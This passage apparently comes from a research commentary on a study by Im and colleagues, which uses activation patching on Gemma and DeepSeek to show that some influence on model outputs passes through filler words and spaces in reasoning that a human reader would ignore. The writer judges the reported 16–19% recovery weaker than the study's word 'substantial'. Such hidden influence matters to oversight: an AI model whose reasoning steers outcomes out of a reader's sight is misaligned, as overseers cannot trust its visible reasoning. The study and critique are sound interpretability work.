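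The added network might use a route that the original model does not, so the researchers also tested the original model with activation patching, at the question and at these filler positions. This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching was about 2 to 8 times as effective at these positions as at the same number of random positions, depending on the model and the positions. In one example, patching made Gemma more likely to describe an author as feeling "guilt" after an apology and less likely to call the author "suspicious".

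This is good evidence that part of the influence passes through words and spaces that a reader of the reasoning would ignore. Im and colleagues call that part substantial, which seems too strong. In the two-word example, a recovery of 19% would mean moving the first word's probability from 0.50 to only about 0.53, when the target is 0.80.
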